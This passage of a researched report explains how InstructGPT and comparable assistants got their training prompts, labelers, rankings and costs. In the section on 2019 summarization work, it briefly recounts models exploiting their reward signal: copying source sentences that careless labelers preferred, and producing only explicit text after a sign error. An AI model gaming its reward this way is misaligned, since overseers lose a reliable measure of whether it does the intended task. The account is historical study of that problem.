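The short answers are a more serious limitation than the names. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most tasks call for short responses. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained copies of one 13-billion-parameter model on a dozen instruction datasets for *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023). Answers in their sample of Super-NaturalInstructions averaged 39 words or word pieces, compared with 213 in Open Assistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote from scratch. Training on Super-NaturalInstructions raised the model's score on a multiple-choice test of knowledge from 42 to 50,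 a larger gain than Open Assistant produced. But on open-ended requests, its answers beat those of an OpenAI model only 4% of the time, compared with 58% for the copy trained on Open Assistant. GPT-4, which judged the answers, tends to prefer long and varied ones, so the gap overstates the difference in usefulness. Still, a model that has learned to answer in a few words won't satisfy someone who wants a letter or an explanation.

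A more varied group of contributors would have helped only partly, because the format excluded many everyday requests. Each task needed one definition that applied to at least a hundred or so inputs, but a question about a particular email, from someone who knows the sender, will probably never come up again in the same form.

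## Where realistic prompts came from, with and without customers

To collect everyday requests, a lab needs people who are asking a model for something. OpenAI had such users from June 2020, when it opened its API, but they seldom typed instructions, so its labelers had to write the first prompts. Anthropic, Google and DeepMind had no customers for their language models in this period. Instead, they asked crowdworkers, and in Google's case also its own staff, to hold conversations with a model.

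### Labelers wrote OpenAI's first prompts

GPT-3's users had learned to type text for the model to continue. Ouyang and colleagues give examples, invented but modeled on real prompts. In one, a user who wants names for a baby boy starts a numbered list with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third line empty. In another, a user who wants a sentence corrected gives the model "She no go to sleep" and its standard form, then adds the sentence that needs fixing. Such prompts were realistic, but few contained an instruction, so they were of little use for teaching a model to follow instructions.

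This left OpenAI with a circular problem. Users would type instructions only to a model that followed them, and OpenAI needed instructions to train one. It asked its labelers to write three kinds of prompt:

- Plain prompts, for which a labeler made up any task. The only condition was that the tasks should vary.
- Few-shot prompts, which combined an instruction with several example questions and answers. The instruction might be "Give the sentiment for a tweet", followed by tweets that the labeler had marked positive or negative.
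- User-based prompts, which matched the uses that people had described when they applied to join the waitlist for the API.

To protect the applicants' privacy, one labeler read a list of applications and wrote vague descriptions of the tasks, leaving out anything specific to one applicant. Other labelers wrote prompts to fit these descriptions. The first dataset therefore drew partly on what OpenAI's future customers said they would do with a model, although they typed none of the prompts themselves. A company could have collected such descriptions with a sign-up form before it had a product.

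OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on the labelers' answers to these prompts and put it on the API in January 2021, about seven months after the API opened.

### How OpenAI collected prompts from users

Users now had a reason to type instructions. OpenAI collected them from the Playground, a web page where people could try its models directly. Each time a user switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI showed a pop-up saying it might train future models on the prompts. It also announced this in its Slack channel for developers. It did not collect prompts from the applications that customers had built on the API, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. More of the prompts therefore probably came from developers trying something out than from people using a finished product.

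OpenAI then cleaned the prompts in several steps:

- It removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text. A developer who tests one prompt on fifty different emails produces fifty such near-copies.
- It kept no more than about 200 prompts from any one customer. (The paper gives the limit per user in one place and per organization in another.)
- Annotators removed personal information, such as names and addresses, before a prompt entered the training set.
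- It put all of a customer's prompts into either the training data or the test data, so that it never tested a model on prompts from a customer whose other prompts had trained it.

The limit affected only the heaviest users. The prompts for reinforcement learning came to about six per customer, which implies roughly 5,200 customers.

These people were not typical of all potential language model users. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group toward the company's own networks. OpenAI dropped the waitlist on November 18, 2021, ten weeks before it made InstructGPT the default, so most of the prompts probably date from the waitlist period (OpenAI, 2021). At least 96% of the dataset was in English.

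### Most demonstrations answered labelers' own prompts

The three training sets differed greatly in how much they relied on customers.

| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (demonstrations) | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model (rankings of outputs) | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning (no human answers) | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

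Labelers, who were paid contractors, wrote the demonstrations and about 89% of the prompts for them. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that labelers provided demonstrations "on prompts submitted by our customers to the API", but that is true of only about one demonstration in nine.

The 89% figure overstates the labelers' share of distinct requests. When a labeler wrote an instruction with several examples, a program turned it into several training prompts, each using a different example as the question and putting the others before it as worked examples. An instruction with five tweets and their sentiments could produce five prompts. As a result, the labelers' prompts had a median length of 324 words or word pieces, compared with 67 for customers' prompts. Ouyang and colleagues count only the resulting prompts, not the separate instructions, so the customers' share of distinct requests was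 higher than 11% by an unknown amount.

Answers to customers' prompts were also longer, averaging 88 words or word pieces, compared with 38 for the labelers' own prompts, because a request to write something takes more text to answer than a request for a tweet's sentiment. Answers to customers' prompts made up a little over a fifth of the demonstration text.

Customers supplied a much larger share of the prompts in the later stages. The reward model was trained mostly on rankings of outputs for customer prompts, and reinforcement learning used only customer prompts. A company with users can get these prompts without paying anyone to write them.

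### What people asked for

Labelers sorted the prompts in the reward model's dataset into ten types. The examples below are adapted from prompts that Ouyang and colleagues wrote to resemble real ones.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Turn these bullet points into a detailed reply to an email |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Give me five ideas for getting excited about my career again |
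| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation with a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make this very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize this customer service conversation and include any complaints |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate the sarcasm in this text from 1 to 10 and explain the rating |
| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |
| Closed question answering (from a supplied text) | 2.6% | What is the moral of this story? |
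| Extraction | 1.9% | List all the place names in this article |

Generation and brainstorming, which have no single right answer, made up about 57% of OpenAI's prompts. Classification and open and closed question answering made up about 18%. Academic datasets have nearly the opposite emphasis. OpenAI counted translation, the largest task type in Super-NaturalInstructions, as rewriting instead of giving it its own category.

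A researcher could have guessed that people would want help with emails and stories, but probably not that requests to write new text would be thirteen times as common as requests for classification. OpenAI could have learned this before it had an instruction-following model, because the prompts people sent to GPT-3 fall into the same ten types and differ mainly in phrasing.

Customers also raised sensitive subjects that labelers seem to have avoided when making up tasks. Labelers marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts, most of which came from customers, as having sensitive content, but only 0.9% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts, most of which came from labelers. Ambiguous prompts were also somewhat more common in the reward model's set, at 7.9% compared with 5.1%. These comparisons are rough because OpenAI changed its marking scheme during the project and not every prompt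 has every mark.

The mix of prompts depended on who was asking and which model they were using. People stop asking for things that a model does badly, and the developers OpenAI had admitted may have wanted marketing copy more often than a random group of people would. Still, the mix was much better evidence of what people wanted than academic datasets were.

### How other labs got a model that people could talk to

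A lab without customers faced the same circular problem as OpenAI, because its crowdworkers also needed a model that would answer them. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, solved it with a long prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes how two of the company's researchers made up 14 conversations between a person and a helpful assistant, totaling about 4,600 words. The researchers put this text before each new request, and the base model, which had up to 52 billion parameters, continued the pattern by answering as the assistant would.

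The two researchers wrote the conversations quickly, before they had built any tests, and did not tune them to improve the results. The conversations total 4,600 words, which at a guess took an afternoon or two to write. Anthropic also trained a copy of the model to make the same predictions without the conversations in its prompt. For a large enough model, this small amount of writing could replace the thousands of labeler-written prompts and answers behind OpenAI's first InstructGPT model, at least as a way to get started.

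DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company, did much the same for Sparrow, a model that answers questions and can search the web for evidence. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) started from a 70-billion-parameter base model and a sample dialogue, which they wrote by hand and revised as they saw how the model behaved.

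Google took a different approach with LaMDA, a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report in *LaMDA* that the pre-training text included 1.12 billion public dialogs, so the base model had already learned to reply when someone spoke to it. The researchers later trained LaMDA to rate replies and used it to select 800,000 turns of safe, sensible, specific and interesting dialog from a sample of 2.5 million turns in the pre-training text. They then fine-tuned LaMDA on the selected turns, which ordinary people had written while talking to each other, not while asking a model for help.

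### Who typed the requests

Anthropic's crowdworkers could ask for help with any text-only task. After each message, the worker saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there, so one conversation produced about four comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) relied mainly on about 30 regular workers, roughly half from Amazon Mechanical Turk and the rest from Upwork, a freelancing site. The Mechanical Turk workers produced at least 80% of the comparisons in a typical week, partly because Anthropic paid them by the task and the others by the hour. A second group, who worked less regularly, mostly tried to provoke harmful responses from the model.

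The workers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness, in three stages:

- 44,000 came from conversations with the model that imitated the 14 sample conversations.
- 52,000 came from a version that usually wrote 16 responses for each one it showed, with a reward model choosing the best.
- 22,000 came from models that Anthropic had trained with RLHF and replaced about once a week for five weeks.

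The workers made another 44,000 comparisons while trying to provoke harmful responses, almost all in the first stage. Like OpenAI, Anthropic used each model to collect data for a better one, but it used hired workers instead of customers. It used no demonstrations, going straight from the imitating model to reinforcement learning.

Google collected three sets of conversations in English. In about 6,400 long ones, people talked to LaMDA about any topic, and five other people rated whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting. Another 8,000 tested safety, and 4,000 centered on finding information. The paper gives both 121,000 and 61,000 turns for the first set; the smaller number may leave out the turns people typed. To collect the safety conversations, Google used 106 volunteers, apparently its own employees, and 20 crowdworkers, though some volunteers are counted more than once.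 A separate group of 116 people judged the replies. Thoppilan and colleagues promised participants not to release the data outside the company.

At DeepMind, a model often wrote the user's requests. In the main task, raters read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several model-written continuations, even when the next turn was the user's. In a second task, people typed the user's side and tried to make the chatbot Sparrow break one of its 23 rules, such as not giving financial advice. The main task produced ordinary dialogues without anyone having to think of a question, but the questions were a model's predictions of what a user would ask.

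### How realistic these conversations were

Crowdworkers have to make up their requests, and all three labs influenced what they came up with. Anthropic gave its workers a list of suggestions, such as pasting in a Wikipedia article and asking questions about it, asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, or having the model turn an angry, profane email into a friendly one. These are good imitations of what people ask for. But Anthropic chose its regular workers largely because their conversations were sophisticated and varied, and it discouraged repetition. Bai and colleagues suspect that experienced workers drifted toward more esoteric subjects as a result.

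Google told the people in its safety conversations not to reveal real personal information. The precaution was sensible, but it excluded much of what makes requests realistic. For example, a person following the rule couldn't paste in a colleague's email and ask what she actually needs.

The labs also wanted different things from their models. LaMDA's raters rewarded replies that were interesting in conversation, and Sparrow's developers limited it to questions and follow-up questions so that they could define success more clearly. Only Anthropic asked people to bring any kind of text task, so only its dataset is a close counterpart to OpenAI's.

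### Whether OpenAI needed its customers

Labelers wrote all the training prompts for OpenAI's first instruction-following model, because there were hardly any instructions from users to collect. Users contributed only through their waitlist applications, which labelers used for one of the three kinds of prompt. A lab without a waitlist could still have collected the other two kinds.

The later models are harder to judge. OpenAI used about 58,000 customer prompts for the reward model and reinforcement learning, or fewer if the two sets overlap. Writing that many would have been a large job for paid labelers, and the small share of sensitive prompts in their earlier work suggests they would have left gaps. Anthropic's figures suggest that a small group could still have done it. At about four comparisons per conversation, its 118,000 helpfulness comparisons represent nearly 30,000 conversations,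 each of which began with a new request. That is close to the 31,144 prompts OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's 30 or so regular workers probably wrote most of the requests.

Anthropic published its results in April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper and more than a year after the first InstructGPT model. The company was new and had to train its own base models first, so the delay doesn't show that a lack of customers held it back. Several of its researchers, including Tom Brown and Ben Mann, had helped write the GPT-3 paper at OpenAI and may have known a good deal about what GPT-3's users wanted. A group without that experience might have given its crowdworkers worse suggestions.

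Labs could also find real requests in public. Well before 2020, people were posting questions on Stack Exchange and Reddit, and other people were voting on the answers. Askell and colleagues trained reward models on these votes, and on vandalism that Wikipedia's editors had reversed, before training them on smaller sets of human judgments. They did this because good data from people talking to models can be expensive, and they found that the earlier training reduced the amount of such data needed. Forum questions aren't quite the same as requests to a model, since people rarely use Stack Exchange to ask for a piece of writing, such as a poem.

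OpenAI could have solved the circular problem more easily than it did. Ouyang and colleagues give an example GPT-3 prompt that introduces "a conversation with an AI assistant" and calls the assistant helpful, creative, clever and very friendly. If GPT-3's users were already turning it into an assistant this way, OpenAI could have put similar text in front of every request and collected instructions from the first months of the API. The answers would have been worse than InstructGPT's, and users might have lost interest. But Anthropic's first 44,000 comparisons came from a model that worked on the same principle, so the answers could have been good enough to keep people using it.

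All of these substitutes required a large base model, which few groups had in 2020 and 2021. A university group could have hired 30 crowdworkers more easily than it could have trained a 52-billion-parameter model for them to talk to. OpenAI's customers supplied free prompts that showed how common each kind of request was and covered subjects that contractors avoided. These prompts probably made InstructGPT better and cheaper, but a model could be trained to follow instructions without them.

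### Public logs of conversations since 2023

Anthropic released its helpfulness data with the 2022 paper, so other groups could train on conversations between crowdworkers and a model. Large public collections of what ordinary users typed appeared only after ChatGPT's release. One early source was ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. In September 2023, the research group LMSYS released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between visitors to its website and 25 models.

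The best-documented collection is WildChat, from AI2, which also made Super-NaturalInstructions. Its researchers put two free chatbots on Hugging Face, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors could use them if they agreed, twice, to let the researchers publish their conversations. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) released a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns. They write that the public still lacked datasets showing how people use such tools in practice. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) gives the exact total as 1,039,785 conversations, collected between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024. A little under half are in English.

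WildChat gives outside researchers roughly what OpenAI obtained from the Playground, on a much larger scale. Each request also comes with an answer from a strong model, so nobody has to write a demonstration. Zhao and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on the conversations could teach a model to follow instructions. *WildFeedback* (2024) looks for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in users' next messages. These signs can replace a labeler's comparisons.

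Like the Playground, a free chatbot attracts a particular group of people. *Trust No Bot* (2024) notes that WildChat's terms may have encouraged people to use it for sensitive or forbidden tasks. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites evidence that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, but still considers WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind.

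*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the period covered by WildChat-4.8M, a larger successor. Much of this traffic appeared to be automated, so the paper used only conversations from before September 2024. It also left out 677,000 conversations from 3,099 internet addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks or were unusually active. OpenAI's earlier limit of about 200 prompts per customer had similarly guarded against a few busy accounts making up much of the dataset.

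These logs came too late to affect the models of 2020 to 2022, but they show that a group can collect realistic prompts using someone else's model, once a good one exists. AI2's site used only OpenAI's models, which AI2 paid for and let people use for free. Someone could have tried the same with GPT-3 in 2021, though only with OpenAI's permission, because the company reviewed applications before they went live.

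Companies still keep most of their logs private. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* is mainly a study of Bing Copilot conversations, which Microsoft's researchers could not release, so they repeated the analysis on WildChat, where others could check it.

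## What OpenAI's labelers did

About 40 contractors produced the human data for InstructGPT. They wrote some 14,400 demonstrations, ranked model outputs for about 51,000 prompts, and judged the finished models. OpenAI's researchers chose them with a test, trained them, and answered their questions as they worked. The researchers had learned to supervise labelers this closely from two earlier summarization projects, the first of which went badly.

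### How summaries went wrong in 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used people's choices to train a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Freelancers from the data-labeling company Scale AI read a text with four model outputs and picked the best one. About 5,000 choices were enough for simple matters of style, such as continuing a story in a happy mood. For summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, the researchers collected 60,000 choices, and the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit.

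For 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts, the labelers preferred the copied summaries to ones people had written. Their instructions required them to reject summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, but did not require them to penalize copying. A copied sentence is almost always accurate and very quick to check, so a labeler who mainly looked for copied text could work fast.

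The researchers had wanted something else. When two of them judged the same Reddit summaries, they picked the same output 61% of the time. A researcher and a labeler did so only 38% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 46%, which seems to be the figure for two labelers.)

The researchers noticed this late because labelers were judging outputs while the model trained. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, the model might already have learned from that person's answers. In one run, a programming error reversed the reward. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that, and the researchers did not stop it because they were asleep. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeler stop the training, as Toyota lets its workers stop the production line. They concluded that data quality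 was the limiting factor in their experiments.

### How the researchers corrected it

For the next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, which left time to check them. They also dealt directly with the labelers, whom they found through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge.

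The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers, discussed disagreements with them, and wrote instructions for a larger group. During paid training, new labelers sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and occasionally had video calls with a researcher. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

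They also changed the task so that labelers read each summary and wrote down what it seemed to mean before seeing the Reddit post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knows the post can easily miss.

Labelers now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Each comparison involved two summaries, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and the figures can't be compared directly with those from 2019. It is unclear which changes helped most. Leaving out data from labelers with lower agreement did not make the reward model more accurate, so training and feedback may have mattered more than firing labelers.

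Stiennon and colleagues report that their dataset of 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours" and significant researcher time. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison. They paid labelers by the hour regardless of output, which removed one reason to rush. They wanted to test whether spending the same hours on writing demonstrations would work as well, but found that too expensive.

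By September 2020, OpenAI had a tested method for managing labelers and some people who knew the work. The summary paper thanks 36 contractors by name, and at least six of them are also among the 39 people the InstructGPT paper thanks.

### Getting hired

Labelers on the summary project had judged only one kind of task. Customers' prompts covered a much broader range, and some dealt with controversial or sensitive subjects. OpenAI therefore wanted people who would notice when a text might hurt or offend someone. It hired freelancers through Upwork, and Scale AI recruited others. Candidates took a test with four parts:

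- They marked which prompts and outputs in a sample were sensitive, meaning that they could arouse strong negative feelings. Some were toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers had marked the same sample and measured how often a candidate agreed.
- They ranked several model outputs for customers' prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for a nuanced response. Researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
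- They said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

Candidates were expected to reach about 75% agreement on each of the first two tasks and to average 6 on the written answers. These cutoffs were soft, and the researchers made the final choice by judgment, without seeing candidates' names. The last question replaced asking about background. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, but it wanted a team that could collectively recognize offensive speech about many kinds of people.

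The cutoff for rankings was demanding. OpenAI's own researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time about summaries, so a strict 75% cutoff might have excluded some of them. But the tasks differed, and a test can use clearer cases than everyday work provides.

Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small because this made it easier to communicate closely with people who were doing the job full-time. But it also limited the team's range of knowledge. None of the labelers were programmers, according to Andresen (2022) in *OpenAI's InstructGPT*, a Scale AI article about a talk by Long Ouyang. Business Insider's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT on everything* describes a later, larger project in which about 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers create tasks from occupations such as agriculture and commercial flying.

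### Instructions that kept changing

New labelers went through onboarding and received detailed written instructions for each task. The researchers rewrote the instructions whenever labelers found them confusing or inconsistent, or when they changed their minds about what to measure. For a while, the researchers asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but labelers had to guess how somebody would use the text, so the researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the output contained violent content or insulted a protected group.

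The instructions for the final evaluation show how much judgment the job required. An output should answer the question a person meant to ask, even if they worded it wrong. It should not assume that "football" means American football. If someone pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply, the output should not make up a claim that the sender is free next weekend. If someone asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should point out that she didn't. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help.

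Labelers asked about hard cases in the chat room, and researchers answered them there. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's views therefore influenced the data through both the instructions and these answers.

The researchers told labelers to reward outputs that admitted uncertainty. When they later asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the density of the ball. They suspect that the instruction was partly responsible for this hedging.

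### Writing demonstrations

Labelers wrote most of their demonstrations for prompts they had made up themselves. Many prompts contained no direct request. A prompt might contain two stories about frogs and space for another, or only the start of a story. Labelers had to infer what the writer wanted. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear or if they didn't know enough about the subject.

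The labelers had only the text to work from. In the earlier email example, a labeler reading "what does she actually need from me?" would see the email but not know the sender or what the user had already promised her. The labeler would therefore have to guess what the user wanted, and the user would have no chance to correct the guess.

Most demonstrations were short. The table gives their lengths in tokens, the short words and parts of longer words that a model processes. One hundred tokens make about 75 English words. The counts include demonstrations that OpenAI kept out of training to check the model.

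| Who wrote the prompt | Demonstrations | Median length | Mean length | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 12,845 | 18 | 38 | 488,000 |
| Customers | 1,533 | 39 | 88 | 135,000 |
| Both | 14,378 | | 43 | 623,000 |

The demonstrations total about 623,000 tokens (12,845 × 38 + 1,533 × 88), or roughly 470,000 words, a little less than *The Lord of the Rings*. If 40 people had split the work evenly, each would have written about 360 demonstrations and under 12,000 words.

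Even the figure of 623,000 tokens overstates how much people composed. A program turned each instruction with several examples into several training items. For an instruction with five tweets and their sentiments, the labeler thought of one task, and the program produced five demonstrations of a single word each. Ouyang and colleagues also mention sampling different sets of examples for the same instruction, which could count the same answer more than once. The figure is therefore an upper limit on the new text in the answers.

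The prompts contain much more repetition. The ones labelers wrote average 437 tokens and total 5.6 million, but each of the five tweets would appear in all five items. If every instruction had five examples, only about a fifth of that text would be new.

### Why labelers ranked several outputs at once

Labelers did more comparisons than demonstrations. For each comparison, a labeler saw a prompt with four to nine outputs and first judged each output alone, scoring it from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. The labeler then ranked all the outputs and was encouraged to mark ties where two were about equally good.

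A ranking of *K* outputs contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so nine outputs give 36. To judge those pairs separately, labelers would have to read the prompt 36 times and each output eight times. To rank the outputs, one labeler reads the prompt and each output once, apart from looking back to settle the order. Ziegler and colleagues had also offered several outputs at a time, in their case four, to spread the effort of reading the prompt. But their labelers picked only the best one, which left the order of the other three unknown. Ranking all four would have given six comparisons instead of three.

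However, the 36 pairs carry less information than 36 separate judgments would, because a labeler who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. Eight judgments between adjacent outputs in the ranking are enough to fix the order of all nine.

Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together. Each output could come up as many as eight times, so the model adapted too closely to the particular outputs it had seen. The researchers solved this by using all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step. The model then processed each output only once instead of once for every pair, so ranking saved computation as well as labor.

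The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts. At 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, these would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus the ties, which OpenAI discarded. OpenAI used another 17,887 prompts to check the reward model. If labelers ranked outputs for every prompt in both sets, the 40 labelers would have averaged nearly 1,300 rankings each, more than three for every demonstration.

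### How often labelers agreed

The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time on which of two outputs for the same prompt was better. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same sources, whose judgments it never used in training. Ouyang and colleagues report that these held-out labelers agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, even though they had not taken the screening test.

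Oddly, the people who skipped the test agreed with each other more, possibly because they had easier comparisons. The held-out labelers judged finished models, so they often saw a poor answer from plain GPT-3 beside a good one from InstructGPT, while most of the rankings used for training compared outputs from similar models. In the work on summaries, agreement ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labelers compared two outputs from one model, to about 85%, when the most proficient labelers compared outputs of clearly different quality. If so, we can learn little about the screening from the gap. OpenAI designed the test largely to find people who were good with sensitive content, which these overall figures don't measure.

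So a different labeler would have reversed the comparison more than a quarter of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But that tripled the work for each comparison, so they usually collected more comparisons with one judgment each. OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT, citing cost.

### Helpfulness in training, truthfulness in evaluation

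When a user asks for something harmful, the aims of the labelers' instructions conflict, because the most helpful output may also be the most dangerous. OpenAI told labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same team did both jobs, so it had to switch priorities.

Ouyang and colleagues write that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. But training for these would have required them to decide when a model should refuse a request, and they left that decision for later work. When to refuse depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

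An exception in the evaluation rules allowed labelers to prefer an output that was much more helpful but slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as it didn't concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application.

As a result, OpenAI graded InstructGPT by a standard that its training data did not fully reflect. The change probably had little effect on grades for poems, but more on grades for responses to questions with false premises or requests for abusive text. It may have made InstructGPT look slightly worse than the training standard would have.

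### Nineteen replies to a survey

OpenAI sent its labelers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. It published the results as percentages, converted here to numbers of people. Eighteen seem to have given a nationality: four were Filipino, four Bangladeshi and three American, and there was one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35. Ten had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, and seven had a master's.

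Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the labelers mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia, but only seven of the 18 had a nationality from either place. Ten listed their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but the published categories don't include South Asian, so some of the Bangladeshis may have chosen the closest category. In a similar survey for the summary project, with 21 replies, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

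The replies about the work were very positive:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions made clear what to do | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 0 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| The pay was fair | 9 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Overall, I'm glad I did this task | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each reply counts for about five percentage points, and more than half the team didn't respond. If everyone who didn't respond had thought the pay unfair, only 17 of 40 people would have been satisfied with it. That is unlikely, but people who enjoy a job are more likely to fill in a voluntary survey about it, and those who had already left may not have received the survey. The client also ran the survey, and freelancers who hope for more work have a reason to be polite even on an anonymous form.

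## What each kind of dataset cost in hours and money

OpenAI has not disclosed what it paid for the human data behind InstructGPT. NeurIPS, the conference that published the InstructGPT paper, uses a checklist to ask researchers whether they reported participants' hourly wage and the total spent on paying them. Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" and pointed to their labeler survey instead.

The other projects had little pay to disclose because researchers and volunteers did the new writing. Their papers list the number of templates and tasks, but only Mishra and colleagues report hours. Any total for 2020–2022 is therefore an estimate. The estimates below combine published counts with assumptions about time and pay, which readers can replace with their own.

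### What OpenAI's labelers earned

The best outside evidence is a May 2023 report by NBC News, which interviewed two contractors who had trained OpenAI's systems. The report gives their pay as "$15 an hour and up", with no benefits. One of them, Alexej Savreux of Kansas City, is among the labelers whom Ouyang and colleagues thank by name, so at least one of NBC's sources had worked on InstructGPT. TechSpot's summary of the report adds that the job helped Savreux out of homelessness and that OpenAI had by then hired more than 1,000 remote contractors.

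The average in 2021 could have been higher or lower than $15. Some people earned more, as "and up" indicates, but most of the labelers in OpenAI's survey were not American, and a company can usually hire freelancers in the Philippines or Bangladesh for less than in Kansas City. The rate is also from two years after most of the work.

The much lower wage often mentioned in discussions of ChatGPT was for a project separate from the demonstrations and rankings for InstructGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes about three dozen workers in Kenya who took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. From November 2021, they labeled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for the outsourcing company Sama. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that detects toxic text. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had left them mentally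 scarred.

Under the Kenyan contracts, OpenAI paid the agency Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered its infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders. The three contracts came to about $200,000, enough for 16,000 hours at that rate, but Sama ended the work early and OpenAI put the final value at about $150,000.

### An estimate for InstructGPT

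OpenAI's labelers wrote 14,378 demonstrations. If they also ranked outputs for every prompt in the reward model's data, they produced 51,094 rankings. At ten minutes for each item and $15 an hour, the cost would be:

(14,378 + 51,094) × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 10,900 hours

10,900 × $15 ≈ $164,000

The demonstrations account for about 2,400 of these hours and $36,000, and the rankings for 8,500 hours and $128,000.

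Many of the demonstrations probably took less than ten minutes to write, since they were often only a few words long, but ranking up to nine outputs may have taken more.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per item, $15 an hour | 10,900 | $164,000 |
| Five minutes per item | 5,500 | $82,000 |
| Twenty minutes per item | 21,800 | $327,000 |
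| Average wage of $5 | 10,900 | $55,000 |
| OpenAI pays an agency $12.50 an hour, as in Kenya | 10,900 | $136,000 |
| OpenAI pays an agency $30 an hour, twice the wage | 10,900 | $327,000 |
| Forty people work full-time for a year (1,800 hours each) | 72,000 | $1.1 million |

The last row is based on a remark by Ouyang and colleagues that their contractors did the task full-time. The 10,900 hours come to only about seven weeks for each of 40 people, but the project ran for more than a year. Some of the difference is work that the first row leaves out, since the labelers also wrote prompts, went through training, and judged the finished models, and OpenAI presumably discarded some of their work. Some labelers may also have stayed for only a few months or spent part of their time on other OpenAI projects. Wages for InstructGPT therefore probably totaled more than $164,000 and well under $1.1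 million.

Researchers' time could easily have cost more than the labelers' wages. If hiring and supervising the labelers took the equivalent of two people for a year, at an assumed $150 an hour including overheads, that time would have cost $540,000. The paper has 20 authors, so two is a plausible guess, but nobody outside the company knows how they divided their time.

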